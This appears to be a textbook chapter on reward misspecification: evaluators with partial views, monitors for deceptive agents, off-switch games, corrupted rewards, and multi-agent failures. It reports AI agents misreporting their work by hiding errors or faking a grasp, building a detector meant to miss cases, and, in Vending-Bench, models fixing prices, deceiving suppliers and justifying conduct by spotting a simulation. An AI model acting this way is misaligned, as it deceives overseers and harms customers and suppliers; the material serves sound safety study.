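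The best plan changes abruptly at the threshold, as it does with the route through the garden. With pc at 0.45, sweeping everything still scores 5.5, so the robot vacuums nothing.

The owner can also give the robot a faster vacuum. If it needs only 1.25 minutes per unit, the robot can remove 8 units, and pc only has to exceed 0.2. But this calculation covers only the hiding place she checks. If the robot can push dirt under the sofa as quickly as under the rug, and she never looks under the sofa, no penalty for dirt under the rug will make it vacuum.

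### The hand that seemed to grasp

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a well-known case of an agent exploiting its evaluators' limited view. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, sets out the training method in full. People watch pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and choose the better clip in each pair. A program finds the reward function that best explains their choices and trains the agent on it. About 900 choices were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to judge but hard to define.

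Another simulated robot was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. It needed no concept of deception to learn this. If a false grasp and a real one look alike on the screen, people choosing between them can't tell which is real, and training may settle on whichever is easier to learn.

OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped the evaluators judge depth. The fix was easy because somebody had noticed the trick and knew what information was missing. The example is a single anecdote, with no figures on how often evaluators were fooled.

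### Training on what evaluators see

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a theory of such cases for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an agent on people's comparisons of behaviour. The agent sees the full state, but the evaluator sees only observations. She forms a belief about what happened and tends to prefer the behaviour with the higher expected return under that belief. Standard RLHF does not account for her limited view, so with unlimited comparisons it favours the policy with the highest apparent return, J_obs, instead of the highest return on the intended measure, J\*.

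For any policy π, let E⁺(π) be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates its results, counting zero when she doesn't, and let E⁻(π) be the average amount by which she underestimates them. Then

J_obs(π) = J\*(π) + E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

Lang and colleagues use these quantities to define two failures, each relative to a policy that is truly best:

- Deceptive inflation: the trained policy has a higher E⁺ and a higher apparent return.
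- Overjustification: the trained policy has a lower E⁻ and a lower true return.

They prove that at least one of them occurs if the trained policy maximizes J_obs but not J\*, and is compared with a policy that maximizes J\* but not J_obs. The trained policy then has a higher J_obs and a lower J\* than the other policy, which the equation allows only if E⁺ has gone up or E⁻ has gone down.

In their example of deceptive inflation, an agent installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose an installation works half the time. Success is worth 5, a visible failure −3, a hidden failure −9, and not trying 0. When the log contains nothing about the software, the evaluator assigns some probability to a hidden failure and the rest to the agent not having tried.

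| What the agent does | True average | Apparent average, if she suspects a hidden failure 10% of the time | Apparent average, if she suspects one 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Installs and shows errors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | −2 | 2.05 | 0.25 |

The agent learns to hide its errors if the evaluator is trusting and to show them if she is suspicious. With these numbers, its behaviour switches when she suspects a hidden failure a third of the time. Lang and colleagues trained agents on their own version of the task across a range of values, and the behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted.

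Too much suspicion causes overjustification. In the second example from Lang and colleagues, a successful installation normally leaves no message, but the agent can produce a long log confirming that it worked. Suppose success is worth 5 to the evaluator and reading the long log takes away 1. If she thinks an empty log means success only 70% of the time, she values the empty log at 3.5 and the long one at 4. The agent learns to produce the long log, although she would be better off without it. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting going over last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

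The theorem applies when each state always produces the same observation and training finds a policy that maximises J_obs. It also depends on the evaluator not knowing which policy she is judging. If she knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, her estimates would be right on average even if she saw nothing, but Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic. An overestimated policy isn't necessarily bad. In some of their examples, the evaluator overestimates the best policy and underestimates a suboptimal one.

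### Monitoring language-model agents

Language-model agents often do most of their work where the user can't see it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, argue that much of these agents' deceptive behaviour arises because evaluators judge the final result without checking the actions that produced it. In one of their examples, from Anthropic's 2025 experiments on reward hacking, a model that had to write a detector for it produced one that looked credible but was designed to miss subtle cases.

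Li and colleagues train a second model, a monitor, to read the full record of what the agent did and point out any deception. A verifier checks the monitor's claim and gives it c points for correctly exposing deception, 0 for correctly reporting that there was none, and −c for anything else. The agent receives its usual reward minus λ times the verifier's score, so it loses reward when the monitor catches it deceiving.

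With a perfect verifier, they prove that honesty is the agent's best policy if the expected penalty for every dishonest policy is larger than that policy's advantage from fooling the evaluator. The proof assumes that some policy is both honest and best on the intended measure. In the rug example, the theorem's condition is stricter than necessary. The camera overrates sweeping by 10 points and vacuuming by none, so the theorem requires an expected penalty above 10. An expected penalty above 5 would be enough, because the robot gives up only 5 points by vacuuming.

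A verifier that makes mistakes can still support honesty if its average error stays below c/2 for every possible record and claim, and the penalty remains large enough. A correct report of no deception is worth 0 and a false accusation −c, so errors below c/2 can't make the accusation worth more than the correct report. A verifier that is accurate on most records can still fail this test, and training gives both the agent and the monitor a reason to find the records where it fails.

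Li and colleagues trained three small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on role-playing, search and shopping tasks. They report that their method reduced deception in role-playing by 26.0% more than the strongest alternative. On the other two tasks, it improved success without deception by 15.3% and 39.8%. The gains persisted when a weaker model monitored a stronger one. This is encouraging evidence for monitoring the whole record, but the models were far smaller than the leading ones and the records were fairly short.

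Longer tasks make the full record harder to use, even when evaluators have access to all of it. *Transect* (2026) uses the term "observability envelope" for what an evaluator can reliably see or infer, and notes that reviewing one agent evaluation can mean reading hundreds or thousands of pages. Tools that summarise the record help, but they may replace unread transcripts with claims that nobody can verify. Wijk and colleagues had this problem after the Hugging Face incident, when they relied on AI agents to read most of the records.

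### When a helpful assistant hides information

An assistant that shares the person's goals has less reason to hide its failures. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) extends assistance games to cases where the person and the assistant may each see only part of the state.

In one example, an assistant installs software on a machine with logging turned off, and the installation works half the time. A person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so she does nothing and both get 0. If the assistant first turns logging on, she runs the experiment only when the log shows that the installation worked, and they average 0.5. The assistant does best by revealing its failures because its reward depends on what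 happens, not on how its work looks to her.

Even so, Emmons and colleagues find three reasons for such an assistant to interfere with what a person sees. They count an action as interference if another action would have the same effect on the world and on the immediate reward but tell the person more.

The assistant may interfere to pass on something it knows. Suppose a person asks for a list of available versions of a package, and only the assistant knows which ones will work with her other software. If it can't send her a message, the best it can do is remove the incompatible versions from the list. This hides the fact that those versions are available, but she learns more from the short list than from the full one if she knows the assistant's policy. Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant has no such reason to interfere if it knows nothing that she doesn't, or if it can tell her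 everything it knows. They add that the problem can remain in practice because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

The assistant may also interfere with what a person sees to find out what she wants. For example, suppose she is choosing between two computers, both built for ordinary processing. The assistant makes one of them look like a graphics machine, so that her choice shows which kind she prefers. It can then choose for her later. The assistant no longer has this reason to interfere if the two can communicate freely.

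Finally, less information can reduce mistakes. Suppose a person must choose between two settings. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. A short summary tells her which setting is better, and the full manual also tells her by how much. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she makes fewer mistakes when the difference is larger, and she averages 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. With the manual, she makes more mistakes when the difference is only 1, and she loses more from these than she gains from making fewer mistakes when it is 7.

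Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities, but real users seldom know that policy. They also assume that the assistant and the person share a reward. An assistant with a different aim could hide versions from the list too, and the person would see the same kind of short list either way.

### When a better-informed person is asked less

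In the basic off-switch game, a robot does well to wait for a rational person's decision because she knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* gives each side some private information. If one side knows everything the other knows, that side can safely make every decision. Telling the person more does not always make the robot defer to her more.

In the paper's example, an assistant has some code that will delete files on a person's computer. The system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is type A or type B, with all six combinations equally likely. Only the assistant knows the code type. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth 0:

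| Version | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

The assistant can run the code or ask first. When it asks, the person sees neither the code nor its type, but she knows the assistant's policy and makes the best decision she can. The average results are as follows.

| Assistant's policy | She sees only the first digit of the version | She sees the full version |
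|---|---|---|
| Asks about both types | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| Runs A, asks about B | 0.83 | 1.33 |
| Asks about A, runs B | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Runs both | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The assistant does best by always asking when she sees only the first digit, and by running code A without asking when she sees the full version.

If the assistant asks about both types of code, she can't tell which one it has, so on version 1.0 she must refuse both and lose the point that code A would have earned. If it asks only about B, she knows that every request is about B, and she can refuse on 1.0 and approve on 1.1. Asking only about B didn't help her before, because she couldn't tell 1.0 from 1.1. But the assistant now runs code A without asking on both versions, so she can't stop it on 1.1, where it does harm.

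If the assistant could tell her the code type, it could always defer and they would average 1.67. The paper proves that an assistant that can communicate everything it observes never needs to act alone. But letting it communicate only some of what it observes may make matters worse. In some constructed games, allowing the assistant one extra message takes it from always deferring to almost never deferring.

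These policies give the person the highest possible average payoff, but the payoffs may leave out something she cares about, and an assistant that acts alone gives her no chance to notice. The results assume a rational person, a single decision, free feedback and rules that both sides know. The examples show that an obvious remedy can backfire, but *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* leaves open how often such cases arise outside constructed games.

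### Checking states and modelling evaluators

A designer's first option is to score the state itself wherever somebody can check it. The robot's owner could weigh the dirt in the vacuum's bag, and so give 5 points for vacuuming and none for sweeping. But a scale is a sensor too, and a robot scored by weight alone could fill the bag with soil from a flowerpot. The owner could instead give points only for dirt that leaves the camera's view and turns up in the bag, so that the robot would have to fool both the camera and the scale to cheat.

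Checking the state usually takes longer than checking the result. A program can instantly compare a flag from ExploitGym with the right answer, but finding out how the agent got the flag may take hours of reading. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few slow checks of the full state with many quick ones. This approach is limited because rare checks need large penalties, as the rug calculation shows.

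When evaluators can't see the whole state, designers can model what the evaluators do see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small tests based on their installation examples. Training that accounted for the evaluator's limited view found the best policy in three of the tests, while training that ignored it found the best policy in none. The researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck.

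More feedback can't remove the cause of these failures. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the evaluator's choices never show whether she values the two cases differently. A reward function that gives an enormous value to success with suppressed errors fits all her feedback, and an agent trained on it would suppress them. To infer returns from feedback, designers would also have to know what each evaluator believes after each observation. Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes about these beliefs lead to only small errors in the inferred returns, but their proof covers only cases where the feedback would otherwise be enough to determine those returns.

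### Adding independent observations

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) shows when extra observations can correct a faulty reward signal. In the paper's model, every state has a true reward and an observed one, and the two differ in corrupt states. For example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

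Without further assumptions, no agent can solve this problem. If rewards range from 0 to 1, then for any explanation of what the agent observes, a second explanation fits equally well in which every true reward r is replaced by 1 − r. The agent cannot tell, for example, whether the shower is bad and baking cakes is good, or the reverse. Over t steps, the agent's true returns under the two explanations add up to t, so doing well under one means doing badly under the other. Everitt and colleagues prove that every policy's worst-case loss is at least half the largest loss any policy could have.

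Knowing that corruption is rare isn't enough either. In some constructed environments, at most two states are corrupt and most states are good, yet even an agent that tries to maximise true reward can end up with nearly the worst result. With 100 risky states, it can lose 0.99 out of a possible 1 per step. This is because the agent settles in the state that looks best on its evidence, which may be corrupt.

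The robot learns the reward for showering only while it is in the shower, so it has no other reading to check against. Asking someone in the kitchen would give it one. Suppose at most q states give false readings and the agent can visit every state. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn a state's true reward if it can observe that reward from one state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states. With more than 2q readings, most must be correct. If at most one state is corrupt, readings from three states are enough. Two are enough only if they agree, because the agent can't tell which of two conflicting readings is right.

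Watching a person act may not give an agent enough readings of a state's value, because her actions mainly reveal the value of states she can soon reach. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which an agent in an assistance game systematically misperceives the person's action in one state, wrongly concludes that she likes that state, and stays there.

If designers can't get enough readings, they can use a quantilizer, which picks at random among the high-scoring options. When at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, such an agent loses at most about 0.06 per step on average. That figure assumes good states are plentiful and the agent can stay in any state.

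The majority vote also requires designers to know a limit on how many readings can be wrong. If three checks each fail 10% of the time, independently, most of them are wrong only 2.8% of the time. Three cameras on the same ceiling don't fail independently, because none of them can see under the rug, so whenever one is wrong, most of them are. Even checks that were measured to fail independently in ordinary use may not keep doing so, because an agent that gains from fooling them all at once has a reason to look for situations where they fail together.

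## When several agents share an environment

When several agents act in the same place, each agent's results depend on what the others do. An agent can have the right performance measure, an accurate model of its physical surroundings and a clear view of them, and still help produce a result nobody wants. Designers can give the agents a shared reward or separate rewards, and both arrangements cause problems that a single agent doesn't have.

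### One reward, separate observations

The standard model of a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, define it for agents that can't easily talk while they work, such as two robots that push a box together and lose pushing time whenever they exchange messages. In symbols:

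M = (I, S, {Aᵢ}, {Ωᵢ}, T, O, R)

The model has a set of agents I, and each agent i has its own action set Aᵢ and observation set Ωᵢ. S, T and O mean the same as in a POMDP, except that T depends on all the agents' actions and O covers combinations of their observations. All the agents share a single reward R. Each agent's policy can use only its own observations, and a joint policy consists of one policy per agent. With one agent, the model is an ordinary POMDP.

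If each agent i has its own reward function Rᵢ instead, the model is a stochastic game (partially observable if the agents can't see the full state). There is then no single score to maximise, so researchers usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. Braun points out that an equilibrium need not be the best result available, even for the agents.

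A single agent can summarise everything it has seen in a belief state, but a team can't, because no member has all the observations. Braun's lectures use the example of two agents in front of two doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other. Each agent can open a door or listen for the tiger. Suppose each listens once and hears correctly 80% of the time. An agent that hears the tiger on the left is 80% confident that it is there. If the agents could pool what they heard, that figure would be 94% when they agreed and 50% when they disagreed. The agent thinks it 68% likely that its partner heard the same thing, but it can't tell which pooled figure is right. To choose well, it has to predict what its partner will do, which depends on what the partner heard and what the partner expects it to do.

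### Why exact planning is intractable

A planner could avoid this regress by working out every agent's policy in advance, but there are a great many policies to consider. With N agents that each have a actions and o possible observations, the number of deterministic joint policies over h steps is

a^(N(oʰ − 1)/(o − 1))

In the tiger game, each agent has three possible actions and two possible observations. Over four steps, one agent has about 14 million possible policies, and two agents have about 200 trillion joint policies. Over five steps, two agents have about 4 × 10²⁹.

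Bernstein and colleagues prove that no algorithm can solve this planning problem quickly in every case. They consider tasks with fewer steps than states. Planners can solve an ordinary MDP of this kind in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Exact algorithms for a POMDP take exponential time in the worst case. With two or more agents, the problem is complete for the complexity class NEXP. This rules out a polynomial-time algorithm, and any exact algorithm will most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst case.

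The proof takes the puzzle of covering a large grid with tiles so that neighbouring tiles match, and turns it into a team task. The environment picks two squares at random, shows one to each agent, and penalises the agents if the tiles they choose for those squares could not belong to the same correct tiling. Neither agent knows which square the other has seen, so they can avoid every penalty only if their policies already contain a correct tiling of the whole grid. Picking two squares on a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 takes 40 coin flips, so a task of about 40 steps can require a plan for more than a million squares.

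Some teams are much easier to plan for. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) study agents that don't affect one another's movements or observations, and give polynomial-time algorithms for some tasks where the team has to reach a goal. They also find that communication can improve a team's performance but does not lower the worst-case difficulty of any class of problem they consider. When sending a message carries a penalty, a planner also has to decide when each agent should send one.

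For harder team problems, designers can use an approximate method that Braun describes. They hold every agent's policy fixed except one, improve that one, and then move on to the next agent, repeating until no policy changes. Each step is an ordinary POMDP. The method ends in an equilibrium, but there may be a better joint policy that the agents could reach only by changing together.

### Ten vehicles and two roads

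Separate rewards can produce a bad result even when every agent sees everything and plans perfectly. Suppose ten vehicles have to cross a town by one of two roads. The first always takes 10 minutes, and the second takes n minutes when n vehicles use it. Each vehicle minimises its own travel time, which is what its passengers want.

If all ten take the second road, each needs 10 minutes. A vehicle that moved to the first road would still need 10 minutes, so none of them can gain by switching, and the total is 100 minutes. (Nine on the second road and one on the first is also an equilibrium, with a total of 91.) With n vehicles on the second road, the total is

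10(10 − n) + n²

The total travel time is lowest, at 75 minutes, when five vehicles take each road. Those on the second road then need 5 minutes each and those on the first need 10, so nobody is worse off than when all ten shared the second road. But the even split doesn't last, because a vehicle on the first road can save 4 minutes by moving to the second, which would then take 6. The move delays five other vehicles by a minute each and so raises the total by 1 minute, but the moving vehicle's performance measure doesn't include those delays.

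Adding a road can make every traveller's journey worse. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, give an example with six travellers and two routes between a pair of towns. With three travellers on each route, every journey has a cost of 83 units. A new low-cost link is then built between the routes. Travellers who minimise their own cost use the link to combine the two sections that have the lowest cost when empty, and those sections fill up. At the new equilibrium, every journey has a cost of 92. An extra action can never hurt a single agent that plans perfectly, because the agent can ignore it, but it can hurt a group because no traveller can make the others ignore the new link.

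### Difference rewards

One remedy is to charge each vehicle for all the time it adds to the total, including other vehicles' time. On the first road, this is always 10 minutes. On the second, the nth vehicle raises the total from (n − 1)² to n², so it adds

n² − (n − 1)² = 2n − 1

With five vehicles on the second road, each pays 9, less than the 10 it would pay on the first. A sixth would pay 11, so it stays on the first road. Five vehicles on each road is now the only equilibrium.

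Wolpert and Tumer, who worked at NASA, use a general form of this charge. Let G(z) be the score of the whole system when z describes what every agent does. The difference reward of agent i is

Dᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z without i)

In the road example, G is minus the total travel time, so a vehicle's difference reward is −10 on the first road and −(2n − 1) on the second. G(z without i) doesn't depend on what agent i does, so if only agent i changes its action, Dᵢ and G change by the same amount. The agent can therefore gain only by improving the score of the whole system. G was already the sum of the agents' own scores when all ten vehicles crowded onto the second road, so that property alone isn't enough.

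Wolpert and Tumer call their version of this reward the wonderful life utility, after the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees the world as it would have been without him. To make the comparison, the designer removes the agent and leaves everything outside its influence unchanged, so there is no need to work out how the other agents would have behaved without it. All six travellers would also stay off the new link if they faced such a charge, because the first to use it would add 26 units to the total.

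### Own, shared and difference rewards

Designers can also score every agent on G, the performance measure for the whole system. A vehicle whose score is minus the total travel time of all vehicles has the same reason to stay off a crowded road as one penalised for the time it adds to that total.

| | Own result | Shared result | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on the second road | −n | −(10(10 − n) + n²) | −(2n − 1) |
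| Total time at equilibrium | 91 or 100 | 75 | 75 |
| Cost to others | Ignored | Counted | Counted |
| Can an agent see its own effect? | Yes, on itself | Hard in a large team | Usually |
| Information needed | Its own time | Everyone's time | How the total would change without it |

Free riding is a particular risk when designers divide a team's reward among its members. Suppose ten robots clean a building, each clean room is worth 1 point, and the robot that cleans it loses 0.3 points to battery wear. A robot that receives a tenth of the team's points gains 0.1 from cleaning another room and loses 0.3, so it stands idle while the others work. If it receives the team's full total, or its difference reward, it gains the whole point for the room, so it cleans.

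The full total makes learning slow, however, because a robot has to find out from experience which of its habits raise a reward that also varies with everything the other nine do. This is called the credit assignment problem. Suppose each robot's output varies independently from shift to shift, with a standard deviation of 2 rooms. The combined output of the other nine has a standard deviation of 6, which hides the effect of one extra room. To detect a gain of one room at twice its standard error, the robot would have to try the old habit and the new one for about 290 shifts each. In a team of 100, it would need about 3,200 shifts each. A difference reward subtracts what the others did, which removes this noise if the robots' contributions simply add up.

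A difference reward can also require less information than a shared one. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes an experiment in which each agent chooses one of seven nights to attend. Calculating the shared reward requires central communication about all seven nights, which the difference reward avoids. On the second road, a vehicle that knows how the road works can calculate its charge, 2n − 1, from its own travel time n.

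In more complicated systems, designers have to estimate what an agent's actions affect. Wolpert and Tumer did this in simulated data networks and called their estimate rather poor. Their method still did better than the usual approach, in which each router sends its packets along the path with the lowest cost for those packets. The usual approach led to costs per packet up to 32% higher than with their method.

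Neither a shared reward nor a difference reward ensures that agents find the best joint result. Suppose two robots earn 10 points for lifting a heavy box together, lose 1 if only one of them tries, and get 0 if neither does. If each expects the other not to try, neither will, whichever reward they receive. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) makes the related point that when a game has several equally good joint plans, a central planner can pick one, but agents that choose separately may pick parts of different plans.

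### When the shared measure is wrong

These remedies all assume that G is correct. Suppose the town measures travel time only with sensors on the second road. A vehicle on the first road then adds nothing to the measured total, so all ten take it. The sensors record a total of 0 minutes, but the true total is 100.

An error does less damage when only some of the agents have it. If up to five of the ten vehicles use the faulty measure and the rest pay the correct charges, five vehicles still take the second road and the total stays at 75. A sixth faulty vehicle raises the total to 76, and if all ten are faulty it reaches 100, because none take the second road. A shared measure helps agents work together, but it also gives them all the same mistake. Agents with separate measures can still share a mistaken model, especially if they have had the same training or read the same messages. In the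 Hugging Face incident, for example, many agents tried to satisfy a second check that did not exist.

### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

A shared reward can also benefit the team and harm everyone else. If rival shops were all rewarded with their combined profit, they would charge customers as much as a monopoly would. Economists have found that pricing programs can come close to monopoly prices even when each one maximises only its own profit.

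In the best-known experiment, Calvano and others (2020) simulated a market in which learning programs repeatedly set prices. Each program knew the recent prices and learned from its own profits which price to charge next. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, they usually charged well above the competitive price, though below the monopoly price. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, its rival cut too, and over the next few rounds both returned to high prices.

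The threat of retaliation can keep prices high even when each seller cares only about its own profit. Suppose three sellers buy bottles at $1.50 and sell them at $2.15. Thirty customers a day buy from the cheapest seller and split equally when prices tie, so each seller makes $6.50 a day. A seller that drops its price to $2.14 gets all thirty customers and makes $19.20 that day. If the others respond by selling at cost forever, it makes nothing from then on, so it does better keeping its price at $2.15 if its daily discount factor is above about 0.66. If the others only match its new price, it gains $12.70 once and then loses 10 cents a day, so undercutting is profitable for all but the most patient sellers.

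Later studies had language models set prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that pricing agents based on GPT-4 also arrived at prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and that harmless-looking changes to the prompt affected how high the prices went. These studies simulated simple markets with few sellers, so they don't show how often this happens in real markets.

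### Competing vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, has language models run competing vending machines next to each other in a simulation called Vending-Bench Arena. Each model orders stock, sets prices and is scored on its money balance. The models can also email each other, so unlike the pricing programs in Calvano's experiment, they can discuss prices openly.

Several Claude models have used this freedom to form cartels. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview fixed prices, and that Opus 4.8 did so less. In one game, Opus 4.8 reasoned about whether an agreement counted as collusion, concluded that the simulation's rules allowed it, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. Results for three later groups of sellers come from Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the business magazine Inc. Russia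 and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Reported in 2026 | Competing models | Games | Price agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Fable 5, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 5 | Only Fable 5 proposed them. Opus 4.8 accepted and GPT-5.5 never did |
| By August | Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | 6 | Opus 5 proposed or joined them in every game |
| September | Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | 4 | None |

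The prices in the example of three sellers who charge $2.15 for bottles that cost $1.50 come from an agreement that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed. Once its rivals had agreed to the $2.15 minimum, Sol cut its price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and it matched Sol's price the next day. Sol then complained to the simulated management and asked it to punish Opus 5. Management accepted complaints but never acted on them. Over the six games, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one.

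The models' instructions may have encouraged this. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that each model was told to make more money than the others. A seller scored on its own balance gains from an agreement that raises everyone's profits, but one scored on its lead gains nothing if profits rise equally, and does gain by breaking the agreement while the others keep to it. TechRepublic also presents Opus 5's record average balance of $11,182 as a result of this competition. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard lists that figure under the version in which each model runs its business alone, so it isn't evidence that price fixing pays. Fable 5, the only model that proposed agreements in its five games, finished behind both of its competitors.

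Andon Labs also compared two of the models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, in 24 other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of its 12. If the two were equally inclined to collude, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Fable 5 had more opportunities to collude because it sent about six times as many emails to other agents. After Andon Labs adjusted for the difference in volume, Fable 5's rate of emails about coordination was still more than double Opus 4.8's.

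The September result suggests that price fixing is not inevitable when capable models compete. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games, with an average balance of $10,530, and none of the three models colluded. However, all three deceived suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol, for example, kept goods it had not paid for. Four games are too few to show that newer models have stopped fixing prices. The models also often detect that they are in a simulation, and some used this to justify what they did, so their behaviour with real customers could differ.

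A final balance does not measure customers' losses or compliance with competition law, although the owner of a real business would have to care about both. Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later made similar proposals. The measure has the same fault as one that omits the political consequences of a lockdown, and here several agents can exploit the omission together.

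### Types of failure

Manheim (2019) divides multi-agent failures into five types, and the vending machine games contain plausible examples of some of them.

- In accidental steering, several agents together push a system somewhere that at least one of them did not anticipate. Trading programs that all sell when prices fall can cause a crash in this way.
- In a coordination failure, agents with compatible goals get in one another's way, or each waits for the other to lift the box.
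- In adversarial misalignment, one agent takes advantage of the gaps in another's model. Sol profited from rivals that had not expected it to break its own agreement.
- In input spoofing and filtering, one agent controls the information that another receives. Opus 5 invented cheaper offers from other suppliers to get a lower price.
- In goal co-option, one agent gains control of something that another runs on or depends on. Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock, so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

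*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Hammond and others for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts failures by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, as with the heavy box. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as on the two roads. In collusion, agents cooperate when other people don't want them to, as in a cartel.

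Manheim's types are more useful for finding out how a failure happened, and the 2025 report's are more useful for choosing a remedy. Letting the two robots exchange messages would solve their problem with the box, but being able to exchange messages made it easier for the vending machine operators to fix prices. Designers who want agents to cooperate on some matters and compete on others can't simply switch communication on or off.

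### Wrong models of one another

Even correct charges can fail on the two roads if the vehicles predict one another badly. Suppose each vehicle assumes that the other nine will repeat yesterday's choice. All ten start on the second road, where each expects its travel time plus charge to be 19 if it stays and 10 if it switches to the first road, so all ten switch. The next day, each expects a total of only 1 on the empty second road, so all ten go back. Total travel time is 100 minutes every day, although every vehicle has the right measure and knows how the roads work.

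The prediction would be right if the other vehicles kept to their routes. Suppose the vehicles take turns, with only one reconsidering its route each day. The first five leave the second road, the other five stay, and the total settles at 75. More generally, Garrido-Merchán states that a learning agent can treat the other agents as part of an ordinary Markov decision process as long as their policies are fixed. Once the others are learning too, the process the agent is trying to learn keeps changing. Designers who train agents separately and then let them adapt together can therefore lose the good behaviour they saw in training.

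A more sophisticated model of the other agents doesn't necessarily help. A vehicle that expects the other nine to leave the second road should stay on it, but if all ten reason like this, all ten stay. To predict correctly, each vehicle would need to know how far ahead the others are thinking. In the vending machine games, the models knew that they were writing to other AI models but not which ones, so they could not use anything they might have known about a particular model's habits.

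Accurate models of one another help agents coordinate, but their coordination may be good or bad for everyone else. If the ten vehicles could predict one another's routes, correct charges would keep five on each road. If sellers can predict that rivals will punish a price cut, they have a reason to keep prices high, and their customers would be better off if the sellers predicted one another less accurately.
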